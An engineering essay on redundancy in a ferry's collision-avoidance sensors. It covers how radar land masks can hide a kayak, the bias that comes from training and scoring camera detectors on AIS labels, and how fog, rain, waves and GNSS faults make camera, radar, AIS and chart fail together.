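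Software can also mask the water around a charted buoy so that the buoy doesn't keep raising alarms, but the mask hides boats too. A motorboat doing 12 knots would be hidden for at most 16 seconds as it crossed a mask of 50 m radius, but an angler who stopped beside the buoy would stay hidden. It is safer to let each chart entry account for only one detection. If the camera detects two objects where the chart lists one buoy, the software then treats the second as an obstacle.

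### A kayak inside the mask

Suppose the ferry is running parallel to a beach at 12 knots, 150 m off. A kayak 20 m from the beach is paddling straight out at 1.5 m/s, about 3 knots. The ferry is 535 m from the point where their paths cross, and both will reach it in 87 seconds.

The designer has widened the land mask to allow for errors. The charted shoreline may be wrong by 20 m and the ferry's position by 10 m, and a heading error of one degree moves the radar picture by another 10 m at this distance. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 24 m. Tripling that gives a margin of about 75 m, which keeps nearly all land echoes inside the mask. At 2 km the heading error alone moves the radar picture by 35 m, so a single margin for all distances up to 2 km would have to be about 125 m.

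| Margin | Kayak leaves the mask after | Time left then | Time left after 25 s of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 87 s | 62 s |
| 75 m | 37 s | 50 s | 25 s |
| 125 m | 70 s | 17 s | None |

The last column assumes that the tracker needs ten turns of the antenna to confirm the kayak, and that the radar detects it at all. A plastic hull reflects very little of the radar signal, so most of the echo would come from the paddler. The row without a margin is also optimistic, because the beach would produce false tracks.

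The camera has a fair chance of detecting the kayak, which is about 27 pixels long at this distance when seen from the side. But if the software applies the same mask to camera boxes, the mask removes both a correct camera detection and any radar echo. The kayak has no AIS and no chart entry, so nothing else on the ferry would report it.

Camera boxes whose waterline lies on the water should therefore bypass the margin, which exists to deal with radar echoes from land. The radar tracker can also keep tracks inside the margin and pass them on only once they move away from the shore. Autosea similarly suggests labelling stationary tracks near land so that moving ones can form. With the 75 m margin, the kayak would then already have a track when it crossed the edge, and the ferry would have 50 seconds to respond instead of 25.

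## AIS as a check on the camera and as its training labels

The ferry can check its camera against AIS much as it can against charted buoys. For every ship that reports its position, software works out where the ship should appear in the image and looks for a detection box there. AIS covers moving vessels, so in a busy port this check yields results faster than the buoy check, and it tests the camera on objects that matter more for collisions.

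Developers can use the same matching step to make training data. Once the software has paired a box with an AIS report, the report supplies the ship's type and size, so nobody has to enter them by hand. But if developers then use AIS to check a detector trained on AIS reports, the two may agree partly because they have the same gaps.

### From an AIS report to a labelled box

Suppose a developer has recorded AIS along with the ferry's video and wants to label a 250 m container ship crossing the view 2 km away at 14 knots. At that distance, one metre covers about 1.7 pixels in the ferry's camera.

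1. The software selects the ship's AIS reports from around the time of the picture. The latest may be 10 seconds old, and in that time the ship moves 72 m, or 120 pixels.
2. It estimates where the ship was at the moment of the picture, by interpolating between the reports before and after it. At sea the later report hasn't arrived yet, so a live check has to project the last position forward from speed and heading. Labels can therefore be more accurate than the live check.
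3. The reported position normally belongs to the ship's satellite antenna. AIS also gives the distances from that point to the bow, the stern and both sides, so the software can draw the hull's outline on the water. If the antenna is 210 m from the bow, it lies 85 m behind the middle of the ship, or 141 pixels.
4. The software projects the outline into the image. The hull should be about 416 pixels wide, with its waterline 33 pixels below the horizon.
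5. It matches the outline to a box and copies the ship's type, length and heading to that box.

AIS reports don't include a ship's height above the water, so the top of the bounding box has to come from the image. In most published pipelines, an existing detector draws the whole box and AIS data only describes what is in it. If the detector misses a ship, that ship gets no label, however good its AIS data is.

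*Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* gives a formula for the matching step. Each possible pair of box and outline has a cost:

cost = (2Δx + Δbottom + Δwidth) / score

Δx is the sideways distance between the two centres, Δbottom the distance between the lower edges, and Δwidth the difference in width, all as fractions of the image size. The software picks the set of pairs with the lowest total cost and rejects any pair whose cost exceeds a limit. Because the formula divides by the detector's confidence score, a box with a score of 0.3 has three times the cost of an equally well-placed box with a score of 0.9. The vessels that are already hard to detect are therefore the most likely to go unlabelled.

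### Yields and error rates

In *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues (2023) matched AIS reports to ships in pictures from five public webcams beside the Elbe in Hamburg. They interpolated ships' positions from reports sent within 30 seconds of each picture, projected them into the image and assigned each one to the nearest bounding box. Of the 1,285 pairs, 961 (75%) were correct. Accuracy was 85% for fixed cameras and 39% for cameras that pan from side to side.

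One fixed camera supplied 664 of the pairs, and 94% of those were correct. It faces a pier where tugs and service boats move slowly or lie still, so timing errors hardly matter. Only 54% of the pairs from all the other cameras combined were correct, partly because delays in the video streams put the predicted positions well ahead of the ships.

*Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data*, from the same Hamburg group, uses a more complete camera model, which reduced the average projection error from about 60 pixels to 12. The researchers checked a random sample of 500 images by hand.

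| Outcome | Vessels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the right AIS report | 410 | 71% |
| Label from another vessel's report | 24 | 4% |
| No label because AIS data were missing | 141 | 24% |
| No label for another reason | 6 | 1% |

The software matched 95% of the 431 vessels with usable AIS data to the right report. Most of the vessels left without a label had no usable AIS data. These included small craft with Class B equipment, because the researchers used only Class A reports. Of the vessels that got a label, 24 (5.5%) got the wrong one. Nine of those had no AIS data of their own, and the software gave them a neighbour's.

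*Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares whole camera and AIS tracks instead of single positions. Its FVessel dataset contains 26 videos of the Yangtze at Wuhan. The software processes one frame a second and fixes a pair only after more than 15 successful matches. Averaged over ten test clips, 99% of the identities it assigned were right, and it identified ships correctly in 97% of their appearances. In the full dataset, 11 of 107 vessels had no AIS, but all 28 in the test clips had it, so the test doesn't show whether the method would give a boat without AIS another ship's identity.

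*Graph Learning-Driven Multi-Vessel Association* (2025) uses a neural network to compare the tracks, but still lists incomplete AIS data among the difficulties. Liu and colleagues' survey of restricted visibility cites further methods from 2025 and 2026 for ships, shore stations and drones. Better matching can reduce the wrong labels, but it can't label a vessel that sent no report. The gap can also be much larger than in Hamburg. In *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), which uses satellite radar images, only 2,014 of 3,783 ships (53%) had matching AIS data.

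### Independence in operation and in development

Two channels are independent in operation if they use separate equipment, so that a fault in one leaves the other working. They are independent in development if mistakes made in building them have separate sources, for example because each channel has its own training data, calibration measurements and tests.

AIS labelling leaves the first kind of independence intact, because the ferry's camera still works when its AIS receiver fails, and the receiver still works when the lens fogs up. It weakens the second kind. One of the main reasons to put a camera on the ferry is to find boats without AIS, but the detector learns little or nothing from boats that had no AIS when the developer made the recordings.

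Calibrating a camera with AIS can create a similar dependence. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (Carrillo Perez, 2024) presents a dataset of 3,505 harbour images and a method for locating the ships in them. The average position error was 18 m for ships up to 400 m away and 44 m for those between 400 and 1,200 m. According to Gülsoylu and colleagues, the method was calibrated by marking ships' antennas in the images by hand and pairing them with AIS reports. A later comparison with AIS wouldn't reveal a consistent error in those reports, because the calibration would already include it. The same problem arises when a camera's pitch is tuned to match the radar. Gülsoylu and colleagues used piers and the corners of buildings for calibration instead.

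Tracking software can also make the camera's output less independent of AIS while the ship is sailing. When one ship hides another, the tracker by Guo and colleagues discards the bounding boxes in that area and moves the hidden ship's last box by the distance AIS gives. This keeps the track going, but the box's movement then comes from AIS, so comparing it with AIS would not be an independent check.

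Liu and colleagues trained NavEYE's detector on WUTDet, a separate collection of ship images, which kept the training data further apart from the data used to check the camera. How much this helps depends on how WUTDet was labelled.

### What the detector learns from AIS labels

Most detectors treat every part of a training image without a label as background. Suppose 20% of the ten-metre motorboats in the recordings have AIS. The network can't tell from the picture which boats have a transmitter, so it sees similar boats labelled "boat" in one case out of five and "background" in the other four. With an ordinary logarithmic loss, the average loss for these boats is

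−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where p is the network's score and q is the share of boats with a label. The loss is smallest when p = q, so training pushes the score towards 0.2. If the ferry's threshold is 0.5, the detector will then miss the motorboats that do have AIS as well as those that don't. Large ships, nearly all of which have labels, keep scores close to 1.

Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would recover the motorboats but also cause more false alarms from glint and foam. The effect may be weaker in practice, because developers usually start from a network already trained to recognise boats using other images.

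Delays harm the labels of small boats most. If the software places the box from AIS alone, one second of delay shifts the box of a vessel crossing at 12 knots by about 20 pixels at 1 km. A ten-metre motorboat is only 33 pixels long at that distance, so the IoU (the overlap score from the chart challenge) between its shifted box and the true one is about 0.24. For the container ship, which is 831 pixels long, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.95. If an existing detector draws the boxes, the delay can't move them, but it can cause the software to attach the report to a neighbouring boat.

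When AIS supplies the training labels, a ship that reports the wrong type is labelled with the wrong class. *Logic Rules Meet Deep Learning* (2021) used hand-drawn boxes but took each ship's class from the type field in its AIS messages. It collected up to five images per vessel, so one wrong entry could mislabel up to five images. Scattered errors matter less than consistent ones, because the network learns the most common label for vessels that look alike. If most of the pilot boats in a port report the wrong type, the detector will learn that type, and its later agreement with AIS won't show that either is right.

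Large ships also appear in far more frames. In the ferry's camera, a motorboat is at least 20 pixels long out to about 1.7 km, while the container ship stays above that size to the horizon, about 16 km away. If equal numbers of both pass straight through the view at the same speed, the ships appear in about ten times as many frames. If only one motorboat in five has AIS, labelled frames of ships outnumber those of motorboats by about 50 to 1.

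In the Hamburg data, the most frequent vessels were harbour ferries and tour boats, and nearly 70 vessels appeared only once. A developer can limit this imbalance by taking only a few frames from each vessel passage.

### A test that measures 0.97 when recall is 0.86

The missing labels do even more damage when the developer also uses AIS to score the test. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass the ferry, 700 with AIS and 300 without. The detector finds 97% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its true recall is

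0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.86

A test that takes its list of vessels from AIS includes only the 700 that transmit AIS, so it gives a recall of 0.97. The detector misses 141 vessels in all, but the test leaves out 120 of them because they don't transmit AIS. For the same reason, AIS can't make up for those 120 misses at sea. A live check against AIS would also give a recall of about 0.97 and seem to confirm the test.

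Measured precision, by contrast, is too low, because the test counts a correct box around a boat without AIS as a false alarm. The table compares this detector (A) with another (B) that finds only 10% of the boats without AIS. Each also produces 40 empty boxes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recall scored against AIS | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| True precision | 0.96 | 0.95 |
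| Precision scored against AIS | 0.76 | 0.91 |

B has the same recall as A and much better precision when both are scored against AIS. A developer who relied on these scores would choose B, even though it misses 150 more boats than A does.

### The case for AIS labels and the remedies

AIS labels cost little once the software works, and they come from the waters and cameras the ferry will use. They also include a ship's length and heading, which a person can't reliably judge from a picture. But the published AIS-labelled datasets are still small. The Hamburg one has 3,753 images, compared with 100,576 in WUTDet.

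AIS could also label ships in haze or darkness that a person would overlook. Gülsoylu and colleagues lost this advantage because their filtering removed images with heavy fog, poor light or a lens covered in raindrops. Such labels need care, because labelling a completely invisible ship encourages the network to report ships where the image shows none. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) recommends marking images in which the labeller knows what the object is only from other information.

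The most important remedy is a test set in which people have labelled every vessel they can see by hand. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a satellite radar dataset, combines AIS with labels by trained analysts, and warns that fully automatic labelling would miss vessels that don't broadcast. Analysts labelled 437 of its 991 images. The ferry's test set can be much smaller than its training set. To measure a recall of about 0.60 on boats without AIS to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 370 different boats of this kind. If 24% of vessels lack AIS data, as in the Hamburg sample, the developer would have to label about 1,500 vessels to find that many.

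Hand labels can be wrong too. *ABOShips* (2021) describes inconsistent ones in a set of ship images. The researchers looked for them by using a tracker to follow each ship forwards and backwards through the video, which can show where someone labelled a ship in one frame but missed it in another.

For training, the developer can treat unmatched boxes as unknown instead of background and leave those parts of the image out of the loss. In the motorboat example, the network would then learn only from the 20% of boats with labels, and the unlabelled boats would no longer push the score for motorboats towards 0.2. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) similarly keeps unmatched satellite detections and flags them as possible vessels without AIS, which gives people a list to inspect. But this works only if some detector has marked the boat, so a kayak that every detector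 misses is still treated as background.

Training can also allow for wrong or missing labels. *Sea-Scan* (2026) does this for a detector that picks up the sound of ships through a 120 km fibre-optic cable. The detector achieved a detection rate of 97.8% and also picked out 42 possible vessel passages when there was no AIS signal, all with sound consistent with a vessel. A detector can therefore find kinds of vessel that its labels left out, although the 42 passages don't show how many others it missed.

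The remaining option is to take labels from a source that the ferry won't use as a check at sea. A developer could put GPS loggers on borrowed motorboats and kayaks during trials, or mount a lidar on the ferry only while recording training data. The AIS check would then share fewer errors with the camera, though it would still cover only vessels with AIS.

### Labels made from radar

Radar-made labels, such as those Dagdilelis and colleagues used for moving boats, raise the same problem for boats that return no usable echo. The camera would learn to ignore the boats that the radar also misses. For the motorboat, this dependence is more serious than the one created by AIS labelling, because radar is the only channel that backs the camera.

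However, labels made from recorded radar can be more complete than the live radar picture, because the labelling software can use echoes that arrive too late for a live tracker. A weak radar target usually produces some echoes, whereas a boat without AIS never produces a report. If the radar detects a boat on 30% of its turns, 100 seconds of recording contain about 12 echoes. The software can link these and label the frames in between. If the radar first detected a boat at 1 km, the software can also trace it back to earlier frames, when it was farther away.

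This helps with boats that radar detects now and then, but not with a low plastic kayak that returns no usable echo. For radar to back up the camera on such craft, people have to find them in the images and label them by hand.

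## Fog, rain, spray and sea clutter as shared causes of failure

A ferry's radar backs up its camera only if the radar still detects a motorboat when the camera doesn't. A common cause is one condition or fault that makes several channels fail together, even if it affects each one differently. Bad weather is a candidate. Rain blurs the camera's picture and also produces radar echoes that can hide the boat's echo, so the ferry may miss the boat on both. Low sun dazzles the camera but doesn't affect the radar, so it isn't a common cause for this pair.

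Weather has little effect on AIS messages or the electronic chart, but neither shows a small motorboat that isn't transmitting AIS. The ship has to detect such a boat by camera or radar, and could miss it in conditions where both fail.

### Fog

Fog scatters light out of the path between the boat and the camera, and scatters daylight into it. Liu and colleagues' survey of restricted visibility gives the standard formula for the brightness of a foggy image:

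g = f t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here f is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β measures how dense the fog is. The difference in brightness between the object and the fog behind it is (f − A)t, so contrast falls exponentially with distance.

*Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (Feng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, roughly the least a human eye can detect. Since ln(0.02) = −3.912, visibility is 3.912/β.

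| Visibility | Contrast left at 200 m | At 500 m | At 1 km | At 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 82% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 1 km | 46% | 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 300 m | 7% | 0.1% | None | None |

Suppose the motorboat differs from its background by 100 of the image's 256 brightness levels in clear air. In 1 km visibility, the difference falls to 14 levels at 500 m and 2 at 1 km, about as much as the noise in many cameras. Software can restore the difference by dividing by t, but that multiplies the noise by the same factor, which is 50 at 1 km.

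Most controlled fog tests add artificial fog to clear images. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which used images of drones, recall fell much more than precision, so the fog mainly caused missed detections. Removing the fog with software recovered part of the loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector's average precision fell from 0.956 to 0.048 in the heaviest fog. In moderate fog, training on foggy images raised average precision from 0.229 to 0.829, so much of the loss at that level came from the training data rather than missing contrast. These figures may not apply to ships, because drones are small objects against a plain sky.

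Results on real ship images seem to differ. For *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) photographed ships from a port supply vessel off Zhoushan and sorted the test images by condition. The table gives one detector's average precision under each condition.

| Condition | Images | Labelled ships per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 4.0 | 53.6 |
| Fog | 3,380 | 2.9 | 58.2 |
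| Low light | 578 | 4.0 | 61.7 |
| Glare | 900 | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| Rain | 694 | 3.1 | 45.4 |

The detector scored higher in fog than in normal conditions. Fog can't make ships easier to detect, so the way the images were selected and labelled probably explains the difference. Liang and colleagues discarded images with no ships or severe blur, and people labelled the ships they could see. A ship completely hidden by fog therefore has no label, and failing to detect it doesn't lower the detector's score. The foggy images also contain fewer ships on average, which fits this explanation, because fog hides small, distant ships first and leaves those that are easier to detect.

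A fair test needs a list of ships that doesn't depend on seeing them. Feng and colleagues simulated 12,312 harbour and sea images with visibility between 300 m and 4 km. They paired each hazy image with a clear one, so a tester can count the ships hidden by the haze.

Fog has almost no effect on marine radar because its droplets, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, are far smaller than the 3 cm waves of X-band radar. Even fog with a visibility of 50 m removes only about a tenth of the echo's power on the round trip to a boat 5 km away.

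Liu and colleagues' claim that X-band radar "will fail in poor visibility conditions" is too broad. Their own comparison of sensors lists sea clutter, rain and snow among X-band's problems, but not fog. The IMO radar standard specifies S-band for maintaining detection in "fog, rain and sea clutter" and X-band for fine separation, sensitivity and tracking, but nothing in it implies that X-band stops working in poor visibility.

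A trial in fog shows whether the ferry can manage with radar when the camera is nearly useless, but it is a poor test of shared failure because the radar still works. A builder who has tested only on clear and foggy days may have no data from weather that degraded both sensors at the same time.

### Rain

Rain usually hides less of the view than fog. At 16 mm an hour, which is heavy by the IMO standard, visibility is typically still two or three kilometres. But rain streaks the image and leaves drops on the lens. The detector tested on the Zhoushan images scored lowest in rain, 8 points below normal, though the 694 rainy images come from one vessel over three months and may represent only a few showers. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found a similar pattern on roads, with little or no loss in fog for three detectors but losses of 19% to 29% in rain.

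Raindrops reflect radar, and when a drop is much smaller than the wavelength, its echo grows with the fourth power of the frequency. X-band's frequency is about 3.1 times that of S-band, so the same shower returns about 90 times (3.1⁴) as much power at X-band.

Whether the rain hides the motorboat depends on how much rain is in the boat's radar cell, the smallest volume the radar can distinguish. For a beam 1 degree wide and 20 degrees high and a pulse that covers 30 m, the cell at 2 km is about 35 m wide, 370 m high and 30 m deep. The table compares the rain echo from the cell with the IMO standard's figures for a ten-metre boat. The echo is calculated using a common formula for the reflectivity of rain at 16 mm an hour, with a 2-degree beam for S-band.

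| Band | Reflecting area of boat | Rain in the cell at 2 km | Rain in the cell at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-band | 2.5 m² | 1.8 m² | 11 m² |
| S-band | 1.4 m² | 0.04 m² | 0.24 m² |

At 5 km, the X-band echo from the rain is about four times as strong as the boat's. The radar's resolution cell gets wider and taller with distance, so it holds more rain while the boat stays the same size. Clutter filters can suppress much of the rain, but a filter strong enough to clear the screen may also remove the boat. At S-band, the boat's echo is still six times as strong as the rain's.

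These figures are rough because showers vary and real beams have no sharp edges. A designer can get better figures for a particular radar from its manual, because the IMO standard requires manufacturers to state how much detection worsens in rain of 4 and 16 mm an hour, in sea states 2 and 5 (smooth and rough seas), and in combinations of rain and sea state.

Heavy rain is therefore a common cause of failure for the camera and an X-band radar, and both fail at the same distances. When visibility is 2.5 km, the motorboat has 4% of its contrast left at 2 km, and the radar echo from the rain there is nearly as strong as the echo from the boat.

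### Spray, ship motion and boats behind waves

Spray droplets in the air scatter light, and water builds up on the glass in front of the camera, as *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes for cars. A wiper removes only the water on the glass. At sea, spray also leaves salt on the glass when it dries, so the picture can stay hazy after the waves have gone down.

In an example from Yao and colleagues' inland dataset, drops on the lens hide a boat that the radar still detects. Radar is a good backup for this camera fault. But on the open sea, the waves that throw up spray also return radar echoes, so radar is weakest as a backup when the lens is most likely to be wet.

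There is little data on how often this happens. *Nya sensorer* (Rylander, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), a Swedish report on using car sensors on ships, found limited information on how splashing water, salt and ice degrade sensors at sea. *MID* (2024), a newer collection, includes ship images with wave splashes and drops on the lens, but its cameras were on shore.

The ship's motion blurs camera images very little in daylight, but more at dusk, when exposures are longer. If the ferry pitches 5 degrees each way every 8 seconds, the image moves at up to 230 pixels per second. A daylight exposure of a thousandth of a second keeps the blur to about a quarter of a pixel. At dusk, an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears the image over nearly 5 pixels, which is serious for a boat only 7 pixels wide. Under the IMO radar standard, rolling or pitching up to 10 degrees should not substantially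 impair detection.

Waves can also hide a boat from both sensors, because the camera and the radar antenna look across the water from similar heights. Suppose a wave crest stands H above the trough where the boat lies, at a distance s in front of it. From a height h and a distance d, the crest hides the lowest part of the boat, up to a height of about

H − sh/d

In waves 2.5 m high and 60 m long, a boat in a trough is 30 m behind the nearest crest. From 20 m up, the crest hides none of the boat at 200 m, but it hides the lowest 1.3 m at 500 m and the lowest 1.9 m at 1 km. An open boat 1.5 m high is therefore completely hidden in each trough once it is more than 600 m away.

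A boat hidden in a wave trough reappears about every six seconds, when the next crest lifts it. In that time, a camera taking ten pictures a second captures about 60, some with the boat on a crest. The radar antenna turns only two or three times, and may point at the boat while the boat is in a trough. Both sensors sometimes lose the boat at the same time, but each has several chances to detect it over half a minute. Software designed for steady detections may still discard these brief ones as foam or clutter.

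### Sea clutter and the radar's threshold

Waves also return radar echoes, called sea clutter, and the radar has to set its detection threshold above most of them. For simple receiver noise, the threshold is easy to calculate because the chance that the noise exceeds T times its average power is e^(−T). A threshold of 9.2 times the average gives the false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand that the IMO standard uses for clear conditions.

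Steep and breaking waves produce brief spikes in sea clutter far above the average, and the average itself changes from place to place. Many radars therefore estimate the clutter around each cell and adjust the detection threshold to match. According to *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), the usual method works best when neighbouring cells have the same clutter strength, and can cause many false alarms when the clutter fluctuates. Where the clutter is spiky, a threshold low enough to detect weak targets also produces false tracks.

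*Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators* (2026) tested the detection of weak targets by adding artificial echoes to recorded sea clutter. When the target's power was a quarter of the clutter's, the three best detectors found it 13%, 17% and 18% of the time, using eight radar samples per decision. If each antenna turn gave an independent 18% chance of detection, the target would meet the standard for continued tracking, which is detection on at least five of ten turns, only 2% of the time.

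The researchers also allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.005, fifty times the IMO figure. At that rate, a radar picture with 874,000 cells, the size processed in the coastal experiment described next, would contain about 4,400 false detections on every turn of the antenna. A ferry would have to set a higher detection threshold, so it would detect even fewer weak targets.

### Two thresholds in the Trondheim Fjord

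*A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* shows how the choice of detection threshold affects the tracking of actual boats. On 21 March 2025, in winds of only 4 to 6 m/s, the researchers recorded 250 turns of a shore-based X-band radar in Norway, a little over ten minutes of data. They ran a JIPDA tracker with a high threshold (0.9 on the detector's own scale) and a low one (0.12).

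With the high threshold, the map showed no false tracks from clutter, but the tracker never found the *Pioner*, a 4.7 m test boat, or the *Viking*, a stationary fishing boat. It followed a pilot vessel and the second test boat reliably only when they were closer to the radar. With the low threshold, it tracked most of the vessels but also produced many short false tracks.

The third method in the table uses an ordinary tracker for strong echoes and "track-before-detect" for weak ones. Track-before-detect adds up faint echoes along a boat's possible path over several turns of the radar antenna, until together they are strong enough to count as a track. It applies no threshold to the echoes before adding them up.

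| Method | Missed vessels | False tracks | Position | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 477 | 250 | 270 | 607 |
| Low threshold | 240 | 467 | 300 | 621 |
| Hybrid | 102 | 418 | 299 | 551 |

These are error scores averaged over the experiment. With the researchers' settings, missing one vessel gives a score of 247 and missing four gives 495, because the score grows with the square root of the number missed. The high threshold therefore missed between three and four vessels at a typical moment, and the low threshold missed about one. According to the study's text, the high threshold had the highest total error, but by these averages the low threshold did slightly worse.

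The total is a poor guide for a ferry anyway, because it gives a missed boat and a false track the same weight. The false-track scores are also too high because, as in the Italian coastal experiment, correct tracks of ships missing from the reference data counted as false. At least three fishing vessels were missing, which probably explains why the high threshold scored 250 even though its map showed no clutter tracks.

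The hybrid method began tracking the *Pioner* about two minutes and 2 km earlier than the low-threshold tracker. It needed 1.06 seconds of computing for each 2.5-second antenna rotation, so it could run live. It would be harder to use on a ferry, because the researchers removed land echoes with a mask built from long recordings at one fixed spot, and a moving ship has no such recordings. They also tested on a single day with little wind, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the three methods performs in a rough sea.

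A breaking wave can also produce a radar spike and, at the same time, a patch of white foam that the camera detector marks as a boat. A rule that requires reports from both sensors would then accept a boat that isn't there. Waiting a few seconds removes most of these errors, but a designer can't assume that false alarms from the two sensors are independent.

### Small, low boats in any weather

The *Pioner* was hard to track even in a light wind because it sits low in the water and its hull reflects so little that most of its echo came from the outboard engine and the two people on board. Both features remain when the weather improves.

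The boat is also hard for a camera to detect. In the ferry's camera, a 4.7 m boat seen from the side is 16 pixels wide at 1 km, and it is narrower when it heads straight towards the ferry. Rylander and colleagues showed mariners pictures at five resolutions and found that they needed about 18 by 18 pixels to detect a boat under 12 m long, and 35 by 35 to identify it. All the pictures were taken on clear days with the sun behind the camera. By width alone, the *Pioner* would reach 18 pixels at about 870 m, which leaves 56 seconds if it is closing at 30 knots. A neural network may need more or fewer pixels than a person, but it also does worse as the boat gets smaller in the image.

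Small boats tend to be low and to reflect radar weakly, so radar is more likely to miss the boats that the camera misses. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates how often both miss the same boat, even on a calm, clear day. Tests with steel workboats would not reveal this. A useful trial would use a low plastic boat with a GPS logger, first in calm water and then in rain and moderate waves.

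### Thermal cameras and a second radar band

A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of visible light, so it works in darkness and low sun doesn't dazzle it in the same way. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes combining infrared and visible images as a key technique for watching ships in all weathers. Thermal cameras also help in thin haze, because its particles are much smaller than the wavelengths the cameras record. The droplets in dense fog are about the same size as those wavelengths, so thermal cameras help much less there.

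Thermal cameras have lower resolution than ordinary ones, and Liu and colleagues give 640 by 512 pixels as typical. Across the same 60-degree view as the ferry's camera, a ten-metre boat at 1 km would be 5 or 6 pixels wide instead of 33. A warm person in a kayak can stand out against cold water, but only at short range or through a lens with a narrower view. Water blocks heat radiation, so spray on the lens obscures a thermal camera's view at least as badly as an ordinary camera's.

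An S-band radar helps most in heavy rain. International rules require an X-band radar on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, but a second radar, normally S-band, only on ships of 3,000 or more. A small ferry may therefore have only X-band, which rain affects more. But S-band is worse at detecting small objects in clear weather. The IMO standard sets the detection range for a small channel marker at 2 nautical miles for X-band and 1 for S-band.

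| Condition | Camera | Thermal camera | X-band radar | S-band radar | AIS and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses distant objects | Better in haze, poor in dense fog | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Heavy rain | Streaks, low contrast, wet lens | Low contrast, wet lens | Strong rain echoes | Weak rain echoes | Almost no effect |
| High seas | Spray, foam, boats behind waves | Spray, boats behind waves | Wave echoes, boats behind waves | Usually weaker wave echoes, boats behind waves | Charted buoys may drag |
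| Low sun or darkness | Glare or too little light | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Small, low boat | Few pixels | Fewer pixels, but people are warm | Weak echo | Usually weaker echo | Usually no report, no chart entry |

The two radar bands and two kinds of camera compensate well for each other's weaknesses in rain and darkness. Combining them helps much less with detecting a small boat in high seas, because a wave crest that hides the boat blocks all four sensors.

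## Errors in position, heading and time that several channels share

AIS and the electronic chart keep working in weather too bad for the camera and radar, but one faulty satellite receiver can make both AIS and the chart misleading. The camera and radar measure where an object is relative to the ferry, while AIS and the chart give positions on the Earth. To compare these positions, software needs the ferry's own position, its heading and the time. An error in any of these affects several channels, even if each channel is working properly.

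### What each channel depends on

```
satellite signals
  |
  +-- own GNSS receiver
  |     +-- own position --> where AIS ships and charted
  |     |                    objects should appear
  |     +-- clock ---------> time stamps on sensor data
  |
  +-- other ships' GNSS receivers --> positions in AIS reports

compass --> true bearings for camera and radar detections
mast -----> direction in which camera and radar point
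network and power --> all four channels
```

*Spectrum of Liability* describes bridge systems in which a single function supplies both position and time to the other equipment. GPS also synchronises onboard clocks and radar equipment, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). A gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation, but a satellite compass calculates heading from GNSS signals at two or more antennas. On a ferry with a satellite compass, position, heading and time can therefore all come from one source.

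Network and power failures are usually easier to notice than frozen values, because data stop arriving. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* notes that a receiver that loses its signal may keep reporting its last position. A ship travelling at 15 knots would be 500 m from that position after 65 seconds.

Carrying several GPS receivers doesn't help if only one of them feeds the equipment. In May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* passed less than 200 m from a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 m. The ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) found that one of the ship's three GPS units had been giving wrong positions, probably because of an antenna fault. A selector switch sent that unit's data to both chart displays, both radars, the AIS unit and the voyage recorder. The box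 that distributed the data had two inputs, but both carried the same signal. No alarm sounded, because the faulty unit indicated that its accuracy was acceptable.

Ten minutes before the near miss, the second mate checked the ship's position by taking the distance and bearing of a navigation light from the chart display. The display measured both from the false GPS position, so the ship appeared to be on its planned track. The pilot also compared the display with a portable unit, but it used the same GPS data. An autonomous ship's software would make the same mistake if it counted its chart display and its AIS unit as two independent sources of position.

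### A satellite position 500 m out

Suppose the ferry is heading north, with a buoy 1 km ahead and a container ship 5 km ahead, and its GNSS receiver places it 500 m east of its true position. From that false position, both objects should be 500 m further west relative to the ferry.

| Object | Camera and radar | Chart or AIS, from the false position |
|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 1 km, straight ahead | 1.12 km, 27° to the left |
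| Container ship | 5 km, straight ahead | 5.02 km, 5.7° to the left |

Across all the objects, camera and radar disagree with AIS and the chart, two channels against two. If the software takes a majority vote on each object separately, camera and radar outvote the chart on the buoy and AIS on the container ship, two to one each time. The result is good enough to steer around both objects, but the software would wrongly flag the buoy as having drifted and the container ship as reporting a false position.

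Both objects are displaced by 500 m in the same direction, although the angles differ, which suggests another cause. Neither a drifting buoy nor a fault on the container ship would displace both. If five buoys and three ships all show the same displacement, an error in the ferry's own position is by far the most likely explanation. Software can estimate that error by averaging the eight differences. If each difference has an independent error of 60 m, the average has an error of about 21 m.

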